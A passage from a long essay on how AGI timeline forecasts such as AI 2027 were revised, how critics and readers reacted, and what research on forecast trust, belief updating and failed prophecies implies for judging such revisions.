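His inference doesn't hold in general. A doctor who changes a diagnosis after an unexpected scan may have been right to make the earlier one. A large change shows a past mistake only when the forecaster already had evidence of about the same strength, and whether the companies' statements were that strong is debatable. Oddly, Zvi scolded others for their slowness but gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a lower chance of arriving in 2027 than the team did.

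Others thought the reaction was too fast. Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by 22 November he had become less comfortable with that position, as he explained in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). His main objection was that METR had studied only whether AI is automating AI research. Forecasters who expect AGI late often accept that this may happen soon but doubt the next step, because an AI system that excels at AI research might still lack the data it needs to master other fields. METR's report contains no evidence on that step, so it gives those forecasters no reason to change their minds about it.

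This is one of the better criticisms of the November forecast, and it applies more to the team's odds for AGI than to its date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. But Tadepalli also summed up the team's view as "they predict superintelligence in 2027", which treats a probability as a prediction and confuses two milestones. The team had given a 35–65% chance of AI that matches top human experts, and it defines superintelligence as something well beyond that.

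Naam was the most generous of the critics, though he thinks the team's forecasts are badly wrong. He wrote that "none of this is to blame forecasters", since everyone had been building models without data from real work, and he called many of their past predictions stunningly accurate. But he argued that such data now exist and forecasters should use them. Forecasters can act on this criticism more easily than on Marcus's charge that the whole exercise was fiction.

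The press gave the reversal less attention than the METR report that prompted it, which came out while the midterm elections dominated the news. Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as one of three alarmed people and spent much more space on whether METR's evidence deserved trust. Critics had questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. One co-author of the report had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires staff who receive such an offer to withdraw from the project. It had also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The job offer and social ties don't show that the estimate is wrong, but they matter more than usual because outsiders can't see most of the data.

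Mother Jones also found that some former sceptics had partly changed their minds. Marcus doesn't seem to be among them, and any response he has made to the November forecast has attracted little notice. He had used Kokotajlo's later date to support his own view, so his readers could reasonably ask whether the earlier date now counts against it. It is unclear whether Krishnan or other officials have responded to the new forecast.

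### What ordinary readers made of it

Almost everyone quoted so far writes about AI for a living, works in the field or advises a government, but the scenario reached a far larger audience. The team counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks, and a YouTube video about the scenario later drew millions of views. No one appears to have published a survey of whether these people heard about the later dates or the return to 2027, or how either change affected their trust in the authors.

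Lifland's impression is that many readers came to believe, correctly in his view, that AGI could arrive soon. He also thinks people who entered AI safety because of the scenario understand the danger better than they otherwise would. He was disappointed that few people built on the work, for instance by writing good alternative scenarios. His impression of readers may be skewed, though, because forecasters mostly hear from people who care enough to get in touch, and anyone who lost interest after the January headlines would have had little reason to do so.

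The comments under Marcus's post are biased in the opposite direction. One reader had concluded long ago that a language model is only an average of the internet and could never be more than "a large but shallow pool of mediocrity". Another complained that Claude Code fails at basic tasks and that nobody can measure how long a programming job should take. Both already thought AGI was far away, and neither discussed Kokotajlo's reasons for changing his date.

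## Do people trust forecasters less when they change their minds?

Experiments in other fields give some idea of how the changing dates may have affected readers of *AI 2027*. People usually trust a forecast a little less after it changes, but they lose more trust when it turns out to be wrong. They also think better of researchers who admit a mistake than of researchers who deny one. But these experiments were about snowstorms, COVID-19 and psychology findings, and some of the most reassuring results depend on conditions that don't hold for AGI forecasts.

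### Changing a snow forecast

Weather forecasters sometimes put off changing a forecast because they fear the change will confuse people and reduce their trust. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) gives an example from October 2016, when forecasters warned western Washington State on a Wednesday that destructive winds would arrive on Saturday. By late Friday the danger was falling, but the forecasters didn't immediately downgrade their public warning. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

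Burgeno and Joslyn ran three experiments on how changing a forecast affects trust, analysing data from 363, 162 and 158 psychology students at the University of Washington. Each student advised schools whether to close on a series of Wednesdays, using a snow forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday. Students were told to advise closing if they expected at least six inches of snow. They lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for leaving one open in heavy snow, and could earn cash for the points they had left.

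In half of the main trials, the forecast changed by one or two inches between Monday and Tuesday. Tuesday's forecast was exactly right half the time and off by two inches the other half. After learning how much snow had fallen, the students rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale. The table gives their average ratings.

| Forecast | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
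|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged and right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Changed and right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Unchanged and wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Changed and wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Changing the forecast lowered trust by 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61 in the three experiments, and being wrong lowered it by 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79. The two effects were closest in the third experiment, which is also the fairest comparison because every change and every error was two inches and crossed the six-inch line.

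Burgeno and Joslyn advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency. In all three of their experiments, forecasters who changed their forecast and turned out right got higher ratings than those who didn't change and turned out wrong. In the third experiment, though, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

A forecaster deciding whether to change doesn't yet know which number will prove right. Suppose the new number has a 70% chance of being right and the old one has a 30% chance. Using the third experiment's ratings, changing would earn average trust of about 3.11 (0.7 × 3.21 + 0.3 × 2.89), and keeping the old number would earn about 3.29 (0.3 × 3.70 + 0.7 × 3.11). Using the first experiment's ratings, changing would earn slightly more trust than keeping the old number, 3.15 against 3.11.

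So forecasters who cared only about trust might sometimes do better by keeping quiet about new evidence. The stronger argument for updating is that people use the latest number. In the first experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised the students' own estimates by 0.83 inches, compared with 0.11 for an extra inch in Monday's. The students also took a change as a sign of uncertainty. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed schools 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% of the time if it hadn't.

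The students didn't appear to give credit for being right at first. Whenever a changed forecast turned out wrong in the third experiment, Monday's forecast had been correct, yet the students gave those trials the lowest ratings. By analogy, if Kokotajlo had kept his date of 2030 and AGI had then arrived in 2027, people might not have given him much credit for titling his scenario "AI 2027".

### Reversals during the pandemic

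The snow forecasts came from invented companies that people had no feelings about, whereas the changing claims during the pandemic came from politicians and scientists they already liked or disliked.

*When guidance changes*, by Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey, reports an online experiment with 1,900 Americans in early April 2020. Everyone saw the latest projection of coronavirus deaths from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A randomly chosen group also saw how President Trump had earlier played down the threat. Those participants were less likely to revise their own estimates in response to the projection, and reported less trust in the government.

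Reminding participants of the old claim weakened their belief in the new one, which is worrying for anyone who reverses a forecast. But the old claim was Trump's playing down of the threat and the new one was a CDC projection, so some participants may have been reacting to Trump rather than to the inconsistency.

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could raise support for science-based policy in the short term. Messages that emphasized the most alarming projections raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%. But when projections were later reversed, the gain could shrink, and trust in science could fall.

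Someone who makes a confident claim can therefore win support and then lose it by reversing the claim, much as the year in the title *AI 2027* attracted readers and then annoyed some of them. But Kreps and Kriner also found that stressing uncertainty could erode trust in some contexts.

### Admitting a mistake

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that people watching a brief argument thought less of someone who admitted being wrong. The winner of the argument thought better of the person who gave in, which may help explain why Marcus was so pleased with Kokotajlo's later date. But the people who gave in had hardly argued back, so the onlookers may have disliked how easily they were persuaded rather than the admission itself.

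Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, describe that older work and test whether it applies to scientists. They asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce the result of a study, which was the participant's own in some cases and someone else's in others. In the scenario, the original scientist then wrote online either that they seemed to have been wrong or that they still believed the result. Participants rated the damage to that scientist's reputation from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage.

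Participants judging someone else gave an average score of 2.09 after an admission and 2.38 after a refusal. The admission explained about 6% of the variation in their scores. Admitting mainly reduced suspicion of the original study and made no clear difference to the scientist's social reputation, such as whether others would want to collaborate with them.

People who imagined that the study was their own expected more damage (2.87) than people judging someone else's study reported (2.24). Forecasters who hesitate to publish a correction may also overestimate how harshly their colleagues will judge them.

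The public seems to judge scientists similarly. *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) surveyed 4,786 US adults. Respondents rated the ability and ethics of an imaginary Researcher X who had published an interesting result, then rated X again after each of several possible events. The table shows how four of these events changed the ratings, in Cohen's *d*.

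| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher got the same result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to get the result again and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to get the result again and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other research questions | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing the failure helped X's reputation for ability about as much as having the result confirmed did, and helped X's reputation for ethics more. Respondents also became less convinced that the original result was true, so they could doubt the claim without thinking less of the person. They rated X lowest when X moved on without following up, which is the closest match to leaving an old AGI date in place without comment.

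The effect may be smaller in ordinary life than in these ratings. Respondents considered all the events in turn, which encouraged them to compare behaviors, and they knew nothing else about X.

*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* argues that scientists' worries about failed replications may be well-founded, and cites survey evidence. Ebersole and colleagues found that a researcher's ratings fell when someone else couldn't reproduce their result, particularly if the researcher criticised the new study. But the ratings rose above their starting level if the researcher accepted that the original result might be wrong, or ran a further study to find out why the results differed.

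Fetterman and Sassenberg had no condition in which the scientist said nothing, so they couldn't tell whether admission helps or denial hurts. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) added a comparable condition in the second of its two German studies. The 288 participants read an interview with a researcher who called an earlier finding preliminary, called it definite, or said neither. On a six-point scale of integrity and goodwill, the researcher scored 5.00 after expressing doubt, 4.79 after saying neither and 4.23 after claiming certainty.

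The difference between expressing doubt and expressing neither doubt nor certainty was small enough to be chance, as it was in ratings of expertise and of the credibility of future work. Claiming certainty lowered all of these ratings. This suggests that admitting doubt doesn't harm a person's reputation or improve it much, while insisting on an old claim damages it.

In another part of the study, with 322 participants, a researcher gained more by promising to work differently. He discussed reforms meant to make psychology more reliable, and participants rated his expertise at 5.22 if he planned to adopt them, 4.86 if he was undecided and 4.83 if he refused. Together with the credit Researcher X got for publishing a failure, this suggests that people respond more to what a researcher does about a mistake than to expressions of doubt. The *AI 2027* team took this kind of action when it replaced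 its faulty model, though few readers outside the field would have noticed.

### Stating uncertainty from the start

Forecasters may lose less trust when they change a forecast if people knew from the start that it was uncertain. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), an interview with the researcher Charlotte Dries, quotes her team's conclusion that "communicating uncertainty buffers against a loss of trust when evidence changes". Dries said the team studied this because scientific claims during the pandemic had often left out uncertainty. People became irritated when guidance changed because they didn't understand why it had.

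*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* tested a similar idea, that people who have heard things may turn out worse than expected will be less shaken when they do. It used a two-stage experiment about COVID-19 vaccines with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. The results supported telling the public about uncertainty early.

Stating uncertainty as a range may itself slightly lower trust in a number. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found this when they tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people in several countries, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) had earlier tested the common assumption that admitting uncertainty reduces trust, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Their five experiments included a national sample and a field experiment.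 Kerr and colleagues say the growing research on the subject shows that openness about statistical uncertainty doesn't undermine credibility.

Most of these studies concern present facts or outcomes a few months away, and their ranges are usually narrow. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder ran from 2027 to 2070. Readers might take a range that wide as honesty or as a sign that the forecaster knows nothing, and we can't tell which from experiments on narrow ranges.

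Readers' reactions may also depend on what they already believe. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected stated uncertainty to reduce trust more when the evidence fits a person's existing beliefs (*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*). If they are right, a wide range of dates could seem evasive to someone already convinced that AGI will arrive in 2027, but more believable than a single year to a sceptic.

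### False alarms

If 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, many people will call the forecast a false alarm, even though its authors never said they were certain. Weather researchers call the loss of trust after repeated false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. Everyday Psych's *Weather People Psychology* quotes LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) on officials who had lived through earlier false alarms and decided not to close schools and government offices before a winter storm. About a million drivers then tried to leave the city at once on icy roads, causing an 18-hour traffic jam.

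That story is only one case, and the officials may have had other reasons for their decision. Burgeno and Joslyn cite a more controlled study, in which mammography patients who imagined receiving a false positive reported less trust and a greater likelihood of delaying future screening than those who imagined an accurate result. Burgeno and Joslyn also cite evidence that distrust can last long after a forecaster's accuracy improves. Their own experiments don't isolate the effect of false alarms, because half of the wrong forecasts failed to predict a storm that occurred.

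According to Everyday Psych, people trust weather forecasts more when they include a probability. Giving a probability also makes a single wrong forecast easier to defend, if people heard the probability.

### Why the results differ

People judge a change differently depending on whether it helps their side. In Kreps and Kriner's experiments, criticism of COVID-19 science did more damage when it came from Democratic politicians than from Republicans, so the speaker's identity mattered as well as the message. Professional knowledge also makes some difference. Ebersole and colleagues put the same questions to 313 psychology researchers, who mostly agreed with the public but were more forgiving of a colleague who published a result and moved on, perhaps because they had in mind how strongly science rewards new findings.

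How people explain a change of mind affects which part of their reputation suffers. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a science blogger admitted having overgeneralised some results. Readers thought the blogger was more honest and well-meaning, but less expert. In their own first study, with 337 participants, people saw a researcher who doubted his old findings as having more integrity and no less expertise. He had explained that he now knew more about research methods, whereas the blogger's error could have looked careless.

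By the same reasoning, a forecaster who cites new evidence, as Kokotajlo did in April 2026, should keep a reputation for skill. One who admits a coding bug, as Lifland did, may lose some of that reputation but gain one for honesty. The snow forecasts in Burgeno and Joslyn's study changed without explanation, so a forecaster who explains a revision well might lose less trust than their figures suggest.

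The loss of trust also depends on whether people know the outcome when they give their rating. Burgeno and Joslyn asked about trust both before and after the snow fell. Before it fell, changing the forecast lowered trust by 0.17, 0.24 and 0.39 in the three experiments, less each time than it did afterwards. They suggest that once people know the outcome, they can see that a changed forecast which ended up right must have started out wrong.

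### How far this applies to AGI dates

Denying a mistake reduces trust more than admitting it, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AGI forecasters. It held when scientists judged colleagues and when members of the public in the United States and Germany judged researchers, though everyone was judging an imaginary stranger. Ebersole and colleagues point out that they didn't test what happens when rival camps defend or attack a finding. AGI forecasting has such camps, so an admission also gives opponents something to quote, even if it improves the forecaster's standing with undecided readers.

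People who hear the newest AGI date will probably give it the most weight, as the students did with Tuesday's forecast. But the students always saw the forecasts in order, and readers of AI news often don't. When Voss's article presented a January forecast in October 2026, some readers would already have heard of the later changes, while others would have heard of none. Rafkin and colleagues' result suggests that such reminders of an old position could also make the current one less convincing.

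We can only guess how much trust an AGI forecaster loses with each change. Burgeno and Joslyn tested changes of at most two inches and say that larger changes, longer time horizons and subjects other than weather still need testing. They found almost no sign that distrust built up when the same provider kept changing its forecasts. That is only mildly reassuring, because each change concerned a different storm and the students soon learned what had happened. Kokotajlo's changes concern the same few milestones, none of which has arrived yet, so distrust may be more likely to build up.

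A run of changes in one direction could also mislead readers. Burgeno and Joslyn cite studies in which people assumed that a revised forecast would keep moving the same way. Someone who saw the *AI 2027* dates slip during 2025 might have expected them to slip further and been surprised in April 2026. The effect may be weak, since only about a tenth of the students' estimates in the first snow experiment continued the change past Tuesday's number.

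The largest difference is how soon feedback arrives. In the snow experiments, a forecaster who changed a forecast and was right could regain trust within a day. When a forecaster changes an AGI date, any loss of trust is immediate, but any reward for accuracy comes years later, and only if people still remember the forecast. Interim checks, such as grading a scenario's predictions for its first year, can provide only some of that feedback sooner.

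Outside experiments, stating uncertainty probably protects a forecaster's credibility only with people who notice the statement. Experimenters can put it where participants will read it, yet Altenmüller and colleagues still excluded 105 of the 521 people who completed their first study because they failed questions about what the researcher had said. *AI 2027* gave its later median in a footnote, which probably did not protect its credibility with many readers when the dates moved.

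False alarms are likely to damage trust in AGI forecasters too, and that trust would be harder to repair, because a forecaster whose date passes has little to offer except another distant date.

Burgeno and Joslyn also suspect that people are less tolerant of inconsistent advice than of inconsistent numbers. If they are right, the *AI 2027* team has one advantage, because its advice to delay advanced AI stayed much the same in the second half of 2026 while its forecast dates moved by a year or more.

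## How can honest updating be told from a date that keeps moving?

A forecaster who follows the evidence can publish the same series of dates as one who pushes the date back whenever it gets close. Readers often can't judge the evidence, especially when a company has redacted most of it. But a sound forecast can move only within certain limits, whatever the evidence was, and readers can use the published numbers to check whether a forecast stayed within some of them.

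### No predictable direction

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027 but expects to say 50% next month. Then 40% is already too low, because any reason to expect the change is a reason to make it today. Today's probability for a fixed event must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a series with this property a *martingale*.

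The rule doesn't make rises and falls equally likely. A forecaster who is now at 40% might see an 80% chance of a quiet month, after which the forecast would fall to 35%, and a 20% chance of a breakthrough that would raise it to 60%. The average is still 40% (0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 60%). An honest forecaster's number would therefore probably fall slightly, and perhaps do so several times in a row.

Lifland may have come close to breaking the rule in his AXRP interview, where he said the dates he was giving might already be too late and that he might soon revise them. If he expected the revision to move the dates earlier on average, his real estimate was already earlier than the one he stated. One innocent explanation is that a published forecast takes weeks of work and can lag behind what its author believes.

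### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give a test of correct updating that needs only the probabilities a person has stated. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in those probabilities, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero when the person is sure either way. They prove that for someone who updates correctly, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so a person who keeps changing their forecast should, on average, become more certain.

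Their example uses two coin tosses and the chance that both come up heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty at the start (0.25 × 0.75).

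The proof is short. When a probability moves from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster knows p today, and the average value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

The next table applies this to an invented forecaster who gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

| Forecast | Uncertainty | Squared change from the previous forecast |
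|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2400 | – |
| 20% | 0.1600 | 0.0400 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| 15% | 0.1275 | 0.0025 |
| 55% | 0.2475 | 0.1600 |

The movement adds up to 0.2125, but uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.24 to 0.2475, so the forecaster knows no more than at the start. If AGI then arrives with no further revision, the step from 55% to 100% brings the total movement to 0.415. If it doesn't, the step from 55% to zero brings it to 0.515. Either way, uncertainty has fallen from 0.24 to zero, and the forecaster has moved about twice as much as expected.

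That looks bad, but the two sides are equal only on average, and a single record can differ greatly from the average. By Augenblick and Rabin's bound, someone who starts at 40% and updates correctly has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.6. Reaching that total would take about sixteen moves between 15% and 55%. Augenblick and Rabin suspect that the true limit is much lower, about 1.3 for someone who starts at 50%, but even that is more than twice the movement in the example. The jump from 15% to 55% isn't damning either, because someone who is correctly at 15% can have up to a 27% chance (15 ÷ 55) of reaching 55% later.

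Proving from one record that a forecaster moved too little is even harder. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, so an observer can rightly go from 50% to certainty in tiny steps, with almost no total movement by their measure.

A long record is more revealing because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. For 200 independent questions that each start at 50%, total movement should average 50 and fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. These limits are deliberately cautious. Augenblick and Rabin's main test is sharper, but they recommend it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about fifteen records like the one in the table.

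More than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. By this test, their forecasts moved 20% more on average than they should have, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to do the same on others. Prices in a large sports-betting market came close to passing the test. Excess movement therefore seems to be a common habit, and it has more to do with poor updating than with dishonesty.

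Nobody could yet run this test fairly on AGI forecasters. Few of them publish probabilities for fixed dates at regular intervals, and their questions are far from independent, since METR's report alone moved forecasts for more than one milestone. The test is also poor at detecting the fault critics most suspect, which is drift towards one particular answer, such as "AGI is coming soon". It is designed to detect drift back towards 50%, and Augenblick and Rabin say that quite different tests are better at finding drift towards a particular answer.

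Published dates alone can't show whether a forecaster is updating correctly. Augenblick and Rabin show that if people report only the average value they expect, without their uncertainty, any series of changes could come from correct updating. A move from 2027 to 2035 is large for someone whose plausible range is ten years wide, but modest if the range covers a century.

Forecasters can also get the size of each change wrong. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AGI forecasters do the same, they will change their dates too much after each new model release and too little after a major finding. Zvi complained of the second fault when he said forecasters were slow to believe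 the AI companies.

### Why an honest median slips

The no-predictable-direction rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2029. It doesn't apply to a median date. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that begins without it, and that the median is four years away. The yearly chance h then satisfies

(1 − h)⁴ = 0.5

which makes h about 16%. If a year passes without AGI, the forecaster still believes in a 16% yearly chance, so the median is still four years away and the date has moved by a year.

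| Start of year, if AGI has not arrived | Median | Chance of AGI by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | End of 2029 | 50% |
| 2027 | End of 2030 | 41% |
| 2028 | End of 2031 | 29% |
| 2029 | End of 2032 | 16% |
| 2030 | End of 2033 | 0% |

This forecaster has published five different dates without changing their view of how AI develops. The last column still fits the rule. At the start of 2026, the number has a 16% chance of being 100% a year later and an 84% chance of being 41%, which averages 50%. The medians appear to drift in one direction because the table leaves out every future in which AGI arrived and no further median was needed.

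Other beliefs give other rates of slippage. For any forecast, the speed at which the median slips while nothing happens is

today's yearly chance ÷ the yearly chance around the median date

If a forecaster puts the chance of arrival at 5% a year now and 20% a year around the median date, the median will slip by about three months in a year when nothing happens. But if the forecaster thinks the most likely years are passing and a long tail of later dates remains, the median can slip by more than a year each year.

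Uncertainty about the yearly chance of AGI also makes the forecast date slip faster. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two views, one in which AGI has a 30% chance of arriving each year and one in which it has a 5% chance. Their median is about four and a half years away. A year without AGI is evidence for the slower view, so at the end of that year the median is about 5.4 years away. A forecaster who updates correctly will therefore have moved the date back by nearly two years.

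A slipping date therefore doesn't prove that a forecast was wrong, but an error becomes likely when the same forecast keeps failing. Someone who always says that AGI is four years away is giving it even odds of arriving in each four-year period. On those odds, the chance that two periods pass without AGI is 25%, and the chance that five do is about 3%. After twenty years, this person has been either very unlucky or wrong about the rate. Anyone still saying "four years" at that point has also learned nothing from the years without AGI, whereas the forecaster with two views would have moved to a longer wait.

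A second warning sign is that a forecaster's probability for a fixed date repeatedly falls by more than the passing of time explains, and the forecaster gives no reason. In the table, one quiet year lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 from 50% to 41%. A forecaster who holds the same views but drops to 25% should explain the other 16 points. If outsiders can predict the next unexplained drop, the forecaster is ignoring something the outsiders can see.

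By these standards, the record of the *AI 2027* team is too short to show that anyone updated dishonestly. Between February 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, the passage of time would account for less than one of those years, so he must have had reasons for the rest, and the main ones are public. In 2026 he also moved his median to earlier dates, which the passage of time can't explain, because a period in which nothing happens can never make a median earlier.

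A forecaster's view can also change while the predicted date stays the same. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. Counting to the middle of 2027, the wait had shrunk from four and a half years to two and a half. If the chance is the same every year within each forecast, it rose from about 14% a year to 24%. Few readers would have called this a revision, though it was a bigger change of view than some later ones that made headlines.

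### Excuses after a miss

If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters will have to explain why, and some explanations will be more credible than others. Over many years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for political forecasts and returned to them once the outcomes were known. Experts who had said they were 80% sure were right only about half the time. His chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how such experts defended their beliefs. Some said that only the timing was off, and others said that the event had almost happened or that they had made the right mistake.

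The excuse that an event is late but still coming is sound for a forecaster who put a lot of weight on later years in advance. Lifland's August range for the Automated Coder was decades wide, so an arrival in 2033 would be unsurprising under his forecast. The excuse is much weaker for someone whose main claim was the date, because the delay shows that claim was wrong. The excuse also needs an end date, because without one no delay could ever prove the forecast wrong.

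When a forecaster says a predicted event "almost happened", the claim is hard to check. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, reports that the experts Tetlock studied often made this claim for themselves but almost never for others whose predicted events had failed to happen. This suggests testing whether a forecaster who wants credit for nearly being right about 2027 would give the same credit to a sceptic who said 2040 and was wrong because of one lucky discovery.

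A forecaster's claim to have been nearly right is more convincing if they said beforehand what a near miss would look like. Greenblatt's checkpoints for Anthropic's prediction could serve this purpose. A reader could reasonably call the prediction close if, by December 2027, AI is doing nearly all research engineering while people still choose the experiments, but not if AI is only scoring higher on benchmarks.

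The "right mistake" excuse, that it is better to be safe than sorry, can justify an action but not a forecast. In Burgeno and Joslyn's snow experiments, the penalty for leaving a school open in heavy snow was three times the penalty for closing it, so closing made sense whenever the chance of heavy snow was above one in three. Closing the schools at 40% was therefore a good decision even if no snow fell, but an official who announced 90% to make sure that people listened would still have made a bad forecast.

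Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for the excuse. According to Collins, none of the adjustments closed the gap between "hedgehogs", experts who explain most events with one big idea, and the other experts, who forecast better. Collins also notes that experts who began the study confident in their forecasts sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting by the end. Forecasters who argue that AGI is unpredictable after a deadline passes should also have argued it beforehand.

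The AI Futures Project has a respectable version of the "right mistake" argument. It wrote in January 2026 that since the launch of *AI 2027* it had believed AGI might come soon and that people should therefore prepare. If 2027 passes without AGI, that would still have been a good reason to prepare, because a moderate chance of something so large is enough to justify it, but it wouldn't make a forecast above 50% for 2027 any more accurate.

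Some forecasters will point out that they never claimed certainty, which is fair if they published their probabilities. But a forecaster who uses this to excuse a failed 55% forecast can't claim vindication when another 55% forecast comes true.

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues used none of these excuses when their August model failed. That failure was probably easier to admit than the next one would be, because progress had surprised them in the direction of their original scenario. If 2027 is uneventful, they would have to admit an error that their critics have been predicting for years.

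### The comparison with doomsday groups

The best-known account of people whose prediction failed is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When neither came, she announced a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, believers who had avoided publicity now sought it out and tried to win converts. Festinger used the case to introduce his theory of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when the facts contradict a belief they are committed to.

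If *When Prophecy Fails* is right that a failed date can leave believers more committed, that would be a reason to distrust AGI forecasters who carry on after a miss. But *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

Kelly's best evidence is about what the group did before the flood date. The book's argument depends on a sharp increase in recruiting after the prophecy failed, so it describes the earlier efforts as brief. But the researchers' own notes describe members pressing their beliefs on visiting teenagers. They also record Charles Laughead, a leading follower, remarking that a million dollars couldn't buy such publicity. The book says that apparently no one printed the announcement Laughead sent to more than fifty editors and publishers, but Kelly found it in a magazine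 from September 1954.

The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, he criticised Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and declared his doubts were gone. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

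Kelly's evidence is weaker on what the members believed afterwards. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and the group soon broke up. But for later years, Kelly relies heavily on what people didn't say. Followers collected Martin's teachings in 24 volumes, none of which defends the prediction, and he found no record of Laughead or his wife formally recanting. People may stop mentioning a failed prophecy because they no longer believe it or because it embarrasses them. AlterNet's *How a key psychological concept was undermined once 'UFOs failed to arrive'* quotes Poulomi Saha, a Berkeley scholar writing a book about cults, who accuses Kelly of the same "cherrypicking" he finds in Festinger and his colleagues. That is a reasonable criticism of his account of the aftermath, but it doesn't undermine the evidence from the 1954 magazine.

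Kelly also lists studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed prophecies did not increase recruiting and often reduced it. Two influential reviews concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find than collapsed ones, and that some of the supposed survivors had dissolved. Even if most groups do survive, there is little support left for the idea that a failed date normally makes believers try harder to convert others.

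AI safety writers have relied on the book too. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that the book is a source for Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", which argues that after a failure the doubters leave and the remaining group becomes more extreme. The commenter adds that if Kelly is right, the psychologists are a good example of their own theory, because their prediction failed and they went on to promote it with great success.

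Much of the comparison with AGI forecasters fails even if the original book is accurate. Martin named a day, gave no probability, and explained the failure in a way that nobody could test. Kokotajlo and Lifland published probabilities, moved their dates later well before any deadline had passed, and then moved them earlier. They also paid critics who found mistakes in their model. Outsiders can check many of their reasons for revising, such as a bug in the code or a measured change in how fast AI is improving. That is more persuasive than the movement in both directions, which random guessing would also produce.

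Martin's later vagueness about dates fits forecasters better than the more dramatic parts of her story. Within two years of the failed flood, she was telling an Arizona newspaper that no one could know the hour of a cataclysm, though she still believed in the aliens. A forecaster could do the same by replacing "2027" with "soon" and changing nothing else. The social pressures are also similar. The people around Lifland helped to move his date in 2024, and anyone who loses interest in AGI after a quiet 2027 will probably stop publishing forecasts. The remaining forecasters could then look more united than the evidence justifies, even though none of them had changed their mind.

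### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

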